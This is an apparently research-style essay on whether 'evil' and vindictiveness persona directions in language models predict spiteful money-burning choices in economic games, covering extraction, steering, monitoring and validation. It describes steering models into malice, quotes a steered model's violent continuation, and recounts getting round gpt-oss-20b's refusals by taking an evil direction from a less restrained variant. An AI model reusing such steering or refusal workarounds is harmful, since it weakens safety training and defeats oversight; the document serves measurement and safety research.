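# Testing whether malicious persona directions predict spiteful choices in economic games

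## What persona directions and spite are, and why text alone is a weak test

A persona direction is a pattern in the internal activity of a large language model that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil, vindictiveness or altruism. Researchers find one by comparing the model's activity while it writes in character with its activity while it writes normally. They then use it to measure how strongly the trait is present at a given moment, or to push the model towards or away from it. They usually test a malicious direction on text, checking whether the model writes more malicious answers when pushed towards the trait and whether the measurement is higher for answers that sound malicious.

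Economic games offer a different check. Each player's choice helps determine how much money everyone receives, and some games let a player give up money to make another player poorer. The clearest example is money burning, in which a player pays to destroy another player's money and gains nothing material from it. If a direction for evil captures a disposition to harm, it should help predict when a model chooses to burn another player's money.

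Language models can take on malicious characters because of how developers train them. A model first learns to predict text of all kinds, which lets it write as almost any character, and further training then teaches it to play a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that this further training ties models only loosely to the assistant role. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own workings, often moved the models it studied out of that role.

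### Activations, directions and projections

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, called an activation. Activations in real models have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a model answers a set of questions twice, once under an instruction to be malicious and once without it. At one layer, the activations average (4, 3) over the malicious answers and (1, −1) over the ordinary ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the persona direction, (3, 4). Its length is 5, the square root of 3² + 4², so dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a length of one.

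The model then writes a new answer with an average activation of (2, 1). To find how far this lies along the direction, we multiply the matching entries and add the results, which gives a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The malicious average has a projection of 4.8 and the ordinary average has one of −0.2, so the new answer is a little less than halfway from the ordinary average to the malicious one.

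Steering means multiplying the direction by a number, the steering coefficient, and adding the result to the activations while the model generates text. For example, with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a coefficient of 2, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.2, 2.6), and its projection onto the direction rises from 2 to 4. A negative coefficient lowers the projection. Later layers then use the changed activations, which may change what the model writes.

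*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) used these operations on Qwen 2.5-7B but left the direction at its full length. Such choices vary between research groups, so a coefficient of 2 may steer the model much more strongly in one experiment than in another.

A projection discards most of the activation. The activation (−2, 4) is far from (2, 1), but its projection is also 2. A direction also contains whatever differed, on average, between the two sets of answers. If the malicious answers were more theatrical, the direction includes some theatricality too. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, when they built directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Features of the text unrelated to emotion sometimes shifted the readings, and the researchers reduced the effect by removing the main patterns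 of variation in emotionally neutral text.

Researchers generally score text for a trait with a trait judge, a second model that rates how strongly a passage expresses the trait, usually from 0 to 100. They often have it rate coherence too, because strong steering tends to produce nonsense. In one sample from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the prompt is about a person who discovers a flaw in a system, and the steered model continued with a character who longs to wreak havoc on the world at the press of a button. The judge rated the passage 90.1 for evil and 87.9 for coherence. Those scores seem fair, but the passage is fiction, so no other player loses anything when the model writes it, and the model gives up nothing.

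### Spite, vengefulness and punitiveness

The definitions here come from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that works on the risk of astronomical suffering from advanced AI. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if it is motivated to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. The definition therefore covers an agent that wants to harm everyone, which they think is rare among humans, as well as one that wants to harm only members of some group or only those who have broken a rule.

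Vengefulness is spite toward agents that the spiteful agent believes have wronged it. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor classes both spite and vengefulness as preferences. Taylor attributes a preference to an AI system only if the system chooses actions that it believes will bring about the preferred outcome, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. A single cruel choice in a single game is therefore far from enough to establish that a system is spiteful.

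Taylor uses "punitiveness" to mean a tendency to enact or recommend disproportionately large punishments against wrongdoers, whatever the motive. An agent might punish too harshly because it is vengeful, or because it has miscalculated how much punishment would deter the next offence. Taylor therefore wants any measure of punitiveness to distinguish it from ordinary deterrence and norm enforcement, which are both often desirable.

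Selfishness differs from all of these because the harm is a by-product. A selfish player who takes $90 of a shared $100 leaves the other player with little, but would be just as happy to take $90 that belonged to nobody. Without the gain, a selfish player has no reason to harm anyone, whereas a spiteful player may do so even if it means losing money. The same reasoning separates vengefulness from self-interested retaliation. A player can punish a cheat to get better treatment in the next round, but that motive is absent in a final round with nobody watching. Similarly, a player who imposes an enormous fine and keeps it may want the money rather than the punishment.

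Suppose a player values an outcome at *x* − *sy*, where *x* is its own money, *y* is the other player's money and *s* is the weight it puts on the other's loss. A purely selfish player has *s* = 0 and never pays to destroy the other's money. A player with *s* = 0.5 gains whenever it gives up less than 50 cents for each dollar the other loses. The price of harm is the amount a player gives up per dollar the other loses.

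Hostile wording is also distinct from spite, and CLR's definitions don't mention tone. A player can insult its partner and then split the money evenly, or write a polite note and then destroy all of the partner's money.

### Validation against a criterion

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the reasoning that many AI researchers now borrow. In the simplest kind of validation, an investigator gives people a test, independently measures what the test should predict (the criterion), and computes the correlation between the two. A strong correlation is a reason to trust the test because the criterion is separate from the material used to build it.

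The criterion used to check a measure must also be trustworthy. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who counts the dots in a patient's copy of a standard figure as a sign of compulsive rigidity, then checks the count against a psychiatrist's rating. The psychiatrist rated one patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Dot-counting may be as good a sample of rigidity as blotter-straightening, and if the count and the rating agree, we can conclude only that both reflect some common factor.

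A trait judge rates text, and researchers derive the persona direction from text too. They often even use a judge to choose the answers from which they compute the direction. If projections and judge scores then agree on new answers, the agreement could reflect either a disposition to harm or the vocabulary typical of villains.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that projections onto an evil direction tracked how strongly a model's answers expressed evil. Projections were also higher when a persona-based jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training by giving it a character to play) succeeded than when a plain malicious request failed. The direction therefore carries over to prompts beyond those that produced it, which is some evidence in its favour. But both comparisons still rely on the content of what the model wrote, so they don't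 test the direction against an independent criterion.

One might object that a choice in a game is text too, since the model answers by writing "burn" or "keep". It is, but the rules of the game settle what the answer does to each player's payoff, and an experimenter can count the damage without asking whether the sentence sounds cruel. (Whether a payoff means anything to a language model is a harder problem.)

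Two studies give good reason to doubt that a language model's words predict its choices. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models personality questionnaires and then behavioural tasks. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and just 52% of those ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. Instructing models to adopt an agreeable persona sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on how much they deferred to a user's opinion. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), self-reports from 25 models also predicted behaviour poorly, even though the researchers had derived the test scenarios from the questionnaire statements.

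A later experiment gave somewhat more encouraging results. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared questions about broad traits with questions about the specific act the model was about to perform, such as how carefully it intended to play a card game. When the questions and task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at about 0.40 on average over three tasks, which is within the human range. The best broad traits correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07. When the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation, the correlation persisted for some behaviours but fell sharply for others.

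These results come from questionnaires. A direction inside the model might predict choices better, because it does not depend on what the model says about itself. But if directions share the same weakness, a trait as broad as "evil" would predict a particular choice badly. Vindictiveness might work better in games where the other player has done something wrong.

The evidence that directions predict or change a model's behaviour is mixed. Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion directions from short stories and then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities. The model's preference for an activity correlated at 0.71 with readings on the "blissful" direction and at −0.74 with readings on "hostile". Steering along each direction shifted preferences in line with these correlations. The directions therefore predicted something beyond the stories, although the model was only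 stating preferences and gave up nothing by doing so. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, extracted directions for occupations, such as corporate lawyer and law professor. These directions were stable and easy to tell apart in both models tested. Yet steering with them raised the share of answers fully in role by at most 7 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against almost 23 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a direction can represent something well and still have little effect on behaviour.

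A failure to predict choices would also need careful interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the trait, the theory linking the trait to behaviour is wrong, or the experiment tested the theory poorly. If an evil direction failed to predict money burning, the corresponding explanations would be that the direction captures only a style of writing, that the model's representation of "evil" is more about domination or greed than spite, or that the model treated the game as an arithmetic exercise.

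### What depends on the answer

Spite matters to CLR chiefly because it gives agents less reason to settle conflicts. Suppose a fight between two agents would destroy 10 units of each side's resources. A selfish agent counts that as a loss of 10. An agent with *s* = 0.5 counts it as a loss of only 5, because it values the other side's loss as a gain of 5. Macé and colleagues add that a spiteful agent might also create harm for its own sake. They focus on preferences because agents tend to preserve them, so a spiteful preference is likely to last.

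Developers could use a persona direction to monitor a model for such dispositions or remove them. Lu and colleagues already track a model's projection onto the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters, and hold it within a normal range during a conversation. The same method with an evil direction would be useful only if the direction is closely linked to harmful choices. If the direction mostly tracks villainous prose, a monitor would flag a novelist's drafts and miss an agent that politely pays to ruin a competitor. Steering away from the direction might then make the model sound kinder without changing its choices. Steering could also suppress too much punishment. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and a system that never did would be easy to exploit.

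Taylor's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) calls for researchers to compare different methods of measuring the same property and, where the methods disagree, find out which one better predicts behaviour in new contexts. It also calls for them to test whether small changes in wording alter the result, and to search for cases that the measure gets wrong. Taylor concedes that nobody can yet simulate a high-stakes conflict between powerful AI systems well enough to confirm a measure there, and proposes judging measures instead by how well they predict behaviour across the contexts that researchers can check. CLR has since moved its emphasis from measuring harmful properties to understanding how they emerge and how to steer them, according to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, which names spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as particular concerns. Researchers still need a trustworthy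 measure for that work, because without one they cannot tell whether training has made a model more spiteful.

The nearest published experiments steer altruism or forgiveness, as in Sun and Zhang's games and *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), or dark personality traits, as in Berg and Lulla's *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026). None of them steers an evil direction in a money-burning game.

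## Extracting evil and vindictiveness directions and checking them on text

Most recent work on persona directions follows a procedure that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It needs a written description of the trait and a model whose activations researchers can read and change. The details vary between research groups, and some of these differences affect what the direction measures.

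### From a description to a direction

The researcher starts by describing the trait in a sentence or two. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* defines evil as actively seeking to harm people, manipulate them or make them suffer, out of malice. A capable language model then uses the description to write the experimental materials. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had such a model write five pairs of instructions, forty questions and a scoring guide for the trait judge. One instruction in each pair brings out the trait and the other suppresses it. The researchers used half the questions to extract the trait's direction and kept the other half to check it.

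The questions, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash, allow both good and bad answers. The model answers all twenty questions under both instructions in each of five pairs, giving 100 answers with the trait and 100 without it.

Some of these answers will be useless because the model ignored the instruction or wrote nonsense. *Tracing Persona Vectors* kept an answer only if a trait judge scored it above 50 for both the intended character and coherence. Sun and Zhang instead filtered by pairs, keeping a pair only if the answer with the trait scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. Filtering by pairs keeps the questions balanced. If the model refuses to give an evil answer about the wallet but gives a kind one, filtering answers individually keeps only the kind one, and a little of the difference in topic gets into the direction.

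For each remaining answer, the researcher averages the activations at one layer over all the answer's tokens. The direction is the difference between the averages of the two sets, which Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write in essentially this form:

*v* = (1/*n*₊) Σ *h*(*x*₊) − (1/*n*₋) Σ *h*(*x*₋)

Here *h*(*x*) is the average activation for answer *x*. The first sum runs over the *n*₊ answers that express the trait, and the second over the *n*₋ answers that do not.

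An alternative is to use prewritten sentences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure, and took the activation at the last token of each sentence. Matching removes many accidental differences, such as villainous text being longer. The drawback is that the model only processes the sentences and does not generate text that expresses the trait.

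Two prompts can easily differ in more than the trait unless they are matched. To capture formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) contrasts drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about how the quarter went. These prompts also differ in medium and audience.

### Choosing a layer and checking on new text

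Every layer gives its own direction, so the researcher has to choose one. Researchers usually steer at several layers and compare the trait judge's scores. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the average score over ten traits was 71.4 at layer 20 but below 57 at the other four. A few traits accounted for much of the gap. Carelessness, for example, scored 84.4 at layer 20 and no more than 17.5 at the others. The best layer depends on the model. Zeng and colleagues found that it was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

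The layer with the highest trait score can yield garbled text, so *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) chose the layer with the highest trait score among those where coherence was at least 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) used a single layer, about halfway through the model, for every trait. A single layer suits a study of evil, vindictiveness and selfishness, because the angles between directions are meaningful only if the directions come from the same layer. The researcher should also choose the layer before the model plays any games. Qwen 2.5-7B has 28 layers, and if a researcher tries them all and reports the one that best predicts money burning, its result may be due to chance.

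The next step is to check the direction on new questions, with no instruction to be evil. In *Tracing Persona Vectors*, the base model OLMo-3-7B had an average evil score of 1.5 without steering on new prompts describing a character's situation, and steering raised it by 11.2 points. The same direction raised scores by 21.5 points on dialogues and 6.7 on stories. The standard deviations of these gains were more than 20 points, so steering probably left many answers almost unchanged and made a minority very evil.

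The researchers compared these effects with those of two kinds of control direction. One was a random direction of equal length. They computed the other from the same answers after shuffling the labels that marked them as evil or harmless. The real directions for the four traits they studied had effects three to ten times larger than the controls. Shuffling is the more demanding control because it uses the same text as the real direction and removes only the link to the trait.

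Two people also checked the judge's ratings for evil and agreed with them on 93% and 97% of the pairs they saw. Each pair contained one answer the judge had scored below 20 and one it had scored above 70, so these were easy cases. Agreement might be lower on cold or selfish answers, where it is less clear whether there is any malice.

New questions of the same kind are a fairly weak test for a direction that will later be used on payoff tables. Venkatesh and Kurapath included prompts on new topics and in new genres in their checks. A study of spite could add texts about money in which nobody harms anyone, to see whether the projection stays low. It could also report how well the two sets of activations separate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes that steering is more reliable when they separate cleanly, and one of its measures compares the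 distance between the two averages with the spread within each set. If a vindictiveness direction failed to predict punishment, this measure would help show whether the direction was poor to begin with.

### Choosing the opposite pole

A direction is the difference between answers with the trait and answers without it, so it depends on both equally. In *Tracing Persona Vectors*, the evil character, Alex, wants others to suffer and enjoys the pain he causes. His counterpart has a strong ethical compass, helps people by nature and gives thoughtful advice. The resulting direction therefore includes a lack of warmth and helpfulness as well as malice.

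An evil direction can also capture refusal. Zeng and colleagues describe the low end of evil as declining harmful framings and putting the user's safety first. If the direction is built from that contrast, a model's projection could rise merely because the model is willing to go along with a harmful request. The direction can also capture tone, since the directions for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during OLMo-3-7B's pretraining, which suggests that the two are intertwined.

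Comparing a villain with the model's default assistant character does not solve this, because the resulting direction would also contain whatever villains share with other characters unlike the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that the roles least similar to the assistant in Gemma and Llama included the fool as well as the narcissist and the zealot. In Qwen, they included the poet and the pirate.

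The choice of comparison answers matters just as much for vindictiveness. Suppose activations have two entries, the first rising with the wish to hurt a wrongdoer and the second with warmth towards that person. Vindictive answers average (5, 1), forgiving answers (1, 5) and indifferent answers (1, 1). Vindictive minus forgiving gives (4, −4), while vindictive minus indifferent gives (4, 0), and these directions are 45 degrees apart. A cold but harmless answer might have an activation of (1, −3). Its projection onto the first direction is 2.8, the same as for the average vindictive answer. Its projection onto the second is 1, against 5 for the vindictive average, so only the direction built with indifferent answers distinguishes coldness from a wish to hurt.

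Extracting one pole of a trait and reversing its sign saves work, and *Persona Non Grata* gets low conscientiousness this way. Feng and colleagues extracted both poles of each Big Five trait separately and found that they did point in strongly opposed directions. Forgiveness is harder to reverse, because someone who does not forgive may be vengeful, wary or uninterested. Sun and Zhang, for example, prompted for accountability and caution to get the unforgiving side, so reversing their forgiveness direction does not give a direction for revenge.

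### Separate directions and the angles between them

A study of spite should extract separate directions for evil, vindictiveness and selfishness. For evil, the prompts could contrast a character who wants others to suffer with one who is indifferent to how others fare. For vindictiveness, both characters should have suffered the same wrong, but one wants the wrongdoer punished and the other doesn't care what happens to the wrongdoer. For selfishness, one character would pursue only its own gain and the other would weigh everyone's gain equally. All the characters should answer fully and in the same plain tone, so that differences in refusal or rudeness don't affect the directions.

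Selfishness needs its own direction because "evil" text contains so much of it. *Tracing Persona Vectors* sorted evil answers using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil, which are instrumental evil (harm as a means to an end), threatened egotism (attacking someone who has challenged the attacker), idealism (harm justified on moral grounds) and sadism (harm for pleasure). Instrumental evil was the most common type in the steered text with every extraction method. But only sadism clearly fits harm for its own sake, and threatened egotism is the closest to vengefulness. An ordinary evil direction might therefore predict taking another player's money better than it predicts burning it.

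A single model can also have more than one evil direction. The same researchers extracted evil directions from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Each direction made the model more evil on average on all three kinds of prompt, but the cosine of the angle between any two was below 0.5, which means they were more than 60 degrees apart. Changing the trait judge hardly mattered. With descriptions as the source, the evil directions from two different judges had a cosine of 0.99, where 1 would mean they were identical.

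Zeng and colleagues also conclude from Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof that a direction can steer a model successfully without being the only representation of the trait, or a complete one. A null result from testing one evil direction on games therefore applies only to that direction, and another might do better. It would make sense to extract evil in at least two formats and test both.

Selfishness may be hard to extract. When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards "self-interested", the trait score rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, compared with a rise from 2.8 to 96.2 for carelessness at the same coefficient. They attribute the small rise to safety training. However, their method averaged 4.75 out of 5 for the corresponding pole on another benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the difficulty is not universal. Their description of the trait also included being competitive, sceptical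 and direct, which mixes selfishness with bluntness.

Training experiments give another reason to expect overlap. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models to show Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism, psychopathy or a mixture of them. Each of these models scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained to show, partly because the base models already scored higher on Machiavellianism than on the other traits. Compared with the base models' averages, the psychopathic model rose most in psychopathy, by 1.42 points on a 5-point scale. The narcissistic model also rose most in psychopathy, by 1.20 points, and least in narcissism, the trait it was trained to show, by 1.04.

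Researchers should therefore report the cosine for each pair of directions before testing any of them on choices. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, built a direction for the assistant character by contrasting it with five roles from the far end of Lu and colleagues' axis, and reported a cosine of 0.831 with the original axis, an angle of about 34 degrees. Cosines with directions for impoliteness and refusal would also be useful in a study of spite. If evil and selfishness had a cosine of 0.9, a link between the evil projection and money burning would be weak evidence about malice. The researcher could then remove the part of the evil direction that lies along selfishness and test whether the remainder still predicts anything.

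### Evil directions during pretraining

A model can have an evil direction before it has had safety training or learned to chat. *Tracing Persona Vectors* examined 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, from OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. These early models could not follow instructions, so the prompts described Alex in the third person and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do.

An evil direction extracted after only about 0.22% of pretraining already worked. After 0.34% of pretraining, the model without steering continued the prompt "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" with a remark about Alex making things that nobody else could. With evil steering, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them, and that Alex did so. The trait judge scored the steered passage 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

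The direction then changed a good deal. The earliest one had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining, and sadism became more common in the evil answers early on. The early directions could still steer the finished chat model. After pretraining, the effect of evil steering weakened during direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but not during fine-tuning on example answers.

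A second model, Apertus-8B, also had an evil direction at the earliest available checkpoint, but evil directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version. A direction from a base model may therefore work on the chat model built from it, but researchers have to check this for each model.

### Extracting evil from a model that refuses

Safety training can block the procedure at its first step. Zeng and colleagues applied the procedure to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-8B produced usable evil answers, but gpt-oss-20b refused to write any when its instructions contained the word "evil", so there were none to subtract the harmless answers from.

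They avoided this problem by using Amoral-GPT-OSS, a public variant of the same model fine-tuned to complete requests with little regard for honesty or consent. Its answers had an average evil score of 55.6 under the evil instructions and 3.8 under the opposite instructions. The researchers computed a direction from these answers and added it to the original model's activations. With the direction added at layer 14 and a coefficient of 2.5, the original model's evil score reached 61.6.

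The steered model's evil scores averaged 61.6 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 44. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 49, so most answers must have scored close to either 0 (not evil at all) or 100 (extremely evil).

Some of the harmless answers were refusals, and the model also refused in the reasoning it wrote before answering. It would start reasoning towards something harmful, note the problem and return to its safety policy. The same could easily happen in a game. If a steered model declines to burn money, its reasoning may show whether it was never inclined to do so or was inclined to but stopped itself.

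The researchers did not test random or shuffled directions, so it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to the evil direction. They also used gpt-oss-20b as the trait judge, so the model was grading its own steered answers. They had found that its scores followed similar patterns to GPT-4.1-mini's on a different model's text, but that does not rule out a bias towards its own answers.

Researchers may be able to avoid the refusals when extracting a vindictiveness direction, because a safety-trained model may more readily follow a prompt about someone who never forgets an insult than one that uses the word "evil". If the model still refuses, they can reasonably take the direction from a less restrained variant, provided they repeat the check on new text in the original model.

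### Dark traits in Llama-3.3-70B

Berg and Lulla came closer to testing behavior than the studies above did. They steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, and a language model labels the feature based on what activates it.

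They chose features in two ways. First, they took 140 items from questionnaires on dark personality traits and had the model respond to each as a manipulative, entitled character and again as a kind, honest one. Each response was two or three sentences long, because short answers such as "I strongly agree" had produced no useful contrast. They then picked the three features whose activity differed most between the two characters. The labels of these features were about manipulation and control, disregard for society's expectations, and acting without consequences. Second, they searched the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian", and found none of the same features.

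The steered model then filled in a 27-item questionnaire about its own dark traits, said what it would do in 12 short vignettes, such as one where a colleague makes a mistake, and judged 20 moral dilemmas. In half of the dilemmas the harm would achieve little, and in the other half it would prevent something worse. The table gives averages over five runs, with higher scores meaning darker answers. For the last row, the researchers told the model that it was deeply Machiavellian instead of steering it.

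| Condition | Self-report (1–5) | Vignettes (1–5) | Endorsed harm, small benefit | Endorsed harm, large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Features found by contrast, weight 0.2 | 2.72 | 1.60 | 18% | 40% |
| Features found by contrast, weight 0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Features found by contrast, weight −0.4 | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Features found by label, weight 0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
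| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

Features found by contrast raised both self-report and vignette scores, while features found by label raised only self-report scores. Berg and Lulla conclude that contrast features affect the mechanisms behind behaviour, while label features affect only the model's description of itself. But in the dilemmas, label features raised endorsement of harm about as much as contrast features did, which doesn't fit this conclusion well. A safer conclusion is that a feature's label doesn't reliably predict its effects. This favours finding directions by contrast, as the standard procedure does.

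In the vignettes, the score for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4, as did the score for taking credit for a team's work. Retaliation for a public insult, the item closest to vengefulness, rose from 2 to 3.4. On a separate empathy questionnaire, the score for enjoying others' suffering rose from 1.25 to 2.33. Most of these changes look more like selfish exploitation than spite, as might be expected given that the dark character in the prompts manipulates people for personal gain.

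The two vignettes that involved deceiving someone both stayed at the minimum score of 1 under steering. The Machiavellian prompt must have raised both to at least 3, since its average of 4.83 over twelve items is only two points below the maximum total. So scores on these items could change, although two items is a very small number. Berg and Lulla also used a game in which the model sees the payoffs of two options and tells a trusting player which is better. The model's messages were identical in every condition, even under the Machiavellian prompt, and stayed the same when the researchers swapped the payoffs between the options. It was therefore probably not responding to the payoffs at all, which makes the game poor evidence that deception is separate from other dark behaviour.

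Negative steering left the vignette score about unchanged, at 1.33 against 1.38, perhaps because the score was already near its minimum. But endorsement of harm with little benefit rose from 20% to 40%, which a test that used only the vignettes would have missed. Steering away from dark features therefore did not make the model reliably kinder.

Together, the three contrast features raised the vignette score by 0.77, less than the 0.85 sum of their separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). This contradicts Berg and Lulla's further claim that the joint effect exceeds that sum and that the features therefore reinforce one another. However, a few items, including retaliation, rose much more under the combination than under any single feature.

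The effect sizes look very large and need careful interpretation. Berg and Lulla report a *d* of 10.62 for the vignettes, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, but their standard deviation reflects differences between people. Here it reflects differences between five runs of one model on the same twelve items, and it was only about 0.07. The *d* is therefore large mostly because the model answers consistently. The average shifted by 0.77 points on a scale with a range of 4, which is noticeable but not enormous.

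The experiment tested only one model, and no one has independently validated the vignettes. Outside the game, every measure was a rating from 1 to 5, which the model gave after being told it was taking a personality questionnaire. It could endorse retaliating for an insult, or any amount of harm, without losing any money.

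## Money-burning and allocation choices that isolate a wish to harm

Economists have designed several games in which a player can harm another who has done nothing wrong, and doing so changes both players' payoffs. The games differ in how many innocent or selfish explanations the harm could have.

### Why a dictator game cannot show spite

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another player who has no say. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) used it to study whether language models behave altruistically or selfishly. The game is poorly suited to testing for spite because a player who gives nothing keeps all the money, so selfishness alone could explain the choice.

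The earlier formula, *x* − *sy*, also covers generous players if we write it as *x* + *wy*, where *x* is the player's own money and *y* is the other player's. The weight *w* is positive for a generous player and negative for a spiteful one. When the players divide $100, each dollar the dictator keeps changes *x* + *wy* by 1 − *w*, so the dictator keeps everything whenever *w* is below 1. A player who values the other's dollars at 90 cents each therefore makes the same choice as a spiteful player.

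A choice shows spite only if the player pays to make someone else worse off, or at least gains nothing by it. If a player pays *c* to destroy *d* of the other's money, the outcome's value to the player changes by −*c* − *wd*, where *w* is the weight the player puts on the other's money. This change is positive only if *w* is below −*c*/*d*. A player who pays 1 to destroy 5 must have a *w* below −0.2, meaning it would give up more than 20 cents to make the other player lose a dollar.

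A player who refuses to burn at that price may still be spiteful, but less so, so it helps to offer several prices. A player who will pay 1 but not 2 to destroy 5 has a *w* between −0.4 and −0.2.

### Money burning, envy and competition

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes the first money-burning experiment, in which 116 people played in groups of four. The players first won or lost money by betting. Two players in each group, chosen by alphabetical order of surname, could bet more in each round and then received a large gift, which the whole group could see. All four could then pay to destroy one another's money, at a price between 2 and 25 cents per dollar destroyed. They chose anonymously and only once, and the instructions used the neutral word "eliminate".

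Most players (62.5%) burned some money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. When the researchers left out ten people who seemed to have misunderstood the rules, the share of burners barely changed. The price had little effect on whether players burned anything, though they burned less on average at 25 cents than at the lower prices.

These players mostly burned the money of the richest members of their group, and those who had received no gift were especially keen to destroy gift money. Envy or a sense of unfairness, not only spite, could explain both patterns.

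Economists often represent envy with Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, which *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) sets out in terms of envy and guilt:

*U* = *x* − α max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here α is the weight on being behind (envy) and β is the weight on being ahead (guilt). For a player who is behind, paying *c* to destroy *d* shrinks the gap by *d* − *c*. The player gains α(*d* − *c*) from the smaller gap and loses *c*, so it burns if α is above *c*/(*d* − *c*). If paying 1 destroys 5, the threshold is 1/4. A player with α = 0.5 who has 10 while the other has 20 values that outcome at 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. Burning changes the payoffs to 9 and 15, which raises the value to 9 − 0.5 × 6 = 6. A player this envious would therefore burn even with no wish to harm anyone who has less.

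This threshold assumes that the burn does not leave the player ahead of the other. A player who starts level or ahead widens its lead by 4, so the value changes by −1 − 4β. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, β cannot be negative, so such a player never burns. It would burn only if β were below −0.25, meaning that it likes being ahead.

At a one-to-one price, burning takes the same amount from both players and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so neither envy nor a liking for being ahead gives a reason to pay. A player will burn at this price only if *w* is below −1, which means it wants the other's loss more than it minds an equal loss of its own.

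Milder spite is much harder to separate from competitiveness. Suppose a competitive player values an outcome at *x* + *k*(*x* − *y*), where *k* is the weight on its lead. This equals (1 + *k*)*x* − *ky*, and dividing by 1 + *k* gives *x* − [*k*/(1 + *k*)]*y* without changing the player's preferences. A competitive player with *k* = 0.5 therefore makes the same choices as a spiteful player with *w* = −1/3, whatever the payoffs. But *k*/(1 + *k*) is always below 1, so a player who cares only about its own money and its lead never burns at a one-to-one price.

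### The joy of destruction and the fear of being burned

Zizzo and Oswald's players all decided at the same time whether to burn others' money, so some may have burned because they expected others to do the same. One player who had received a gift expected the others to attack and reported, "I fried them first". This is a reason to prefer one-sided games, in which only one player can do harm.

Inequality is easier to remove, as in the joy-of-destruction game, which Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh introduced in 2009. Two anonymous players start with the same amount on average, and each can destroy some of the other's money. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. In the original version, destruction was free and the players met repeatedly. They destroyed money 8.5% of the time when the victim could tell who was responsible,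 and nearly 40% of the time when a random draw might also have caused the loss.

Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann later ran a single-round game in which players could pay 1 unit to destroy 5 of another player's. Players destroyed money 10% of the time when the victim could tell, and 25.8% of the time when chance might have been to blame. But most of those who destroyed money expected to have some of their own destroyed, so fear or retaliation could explain much of the destruction.

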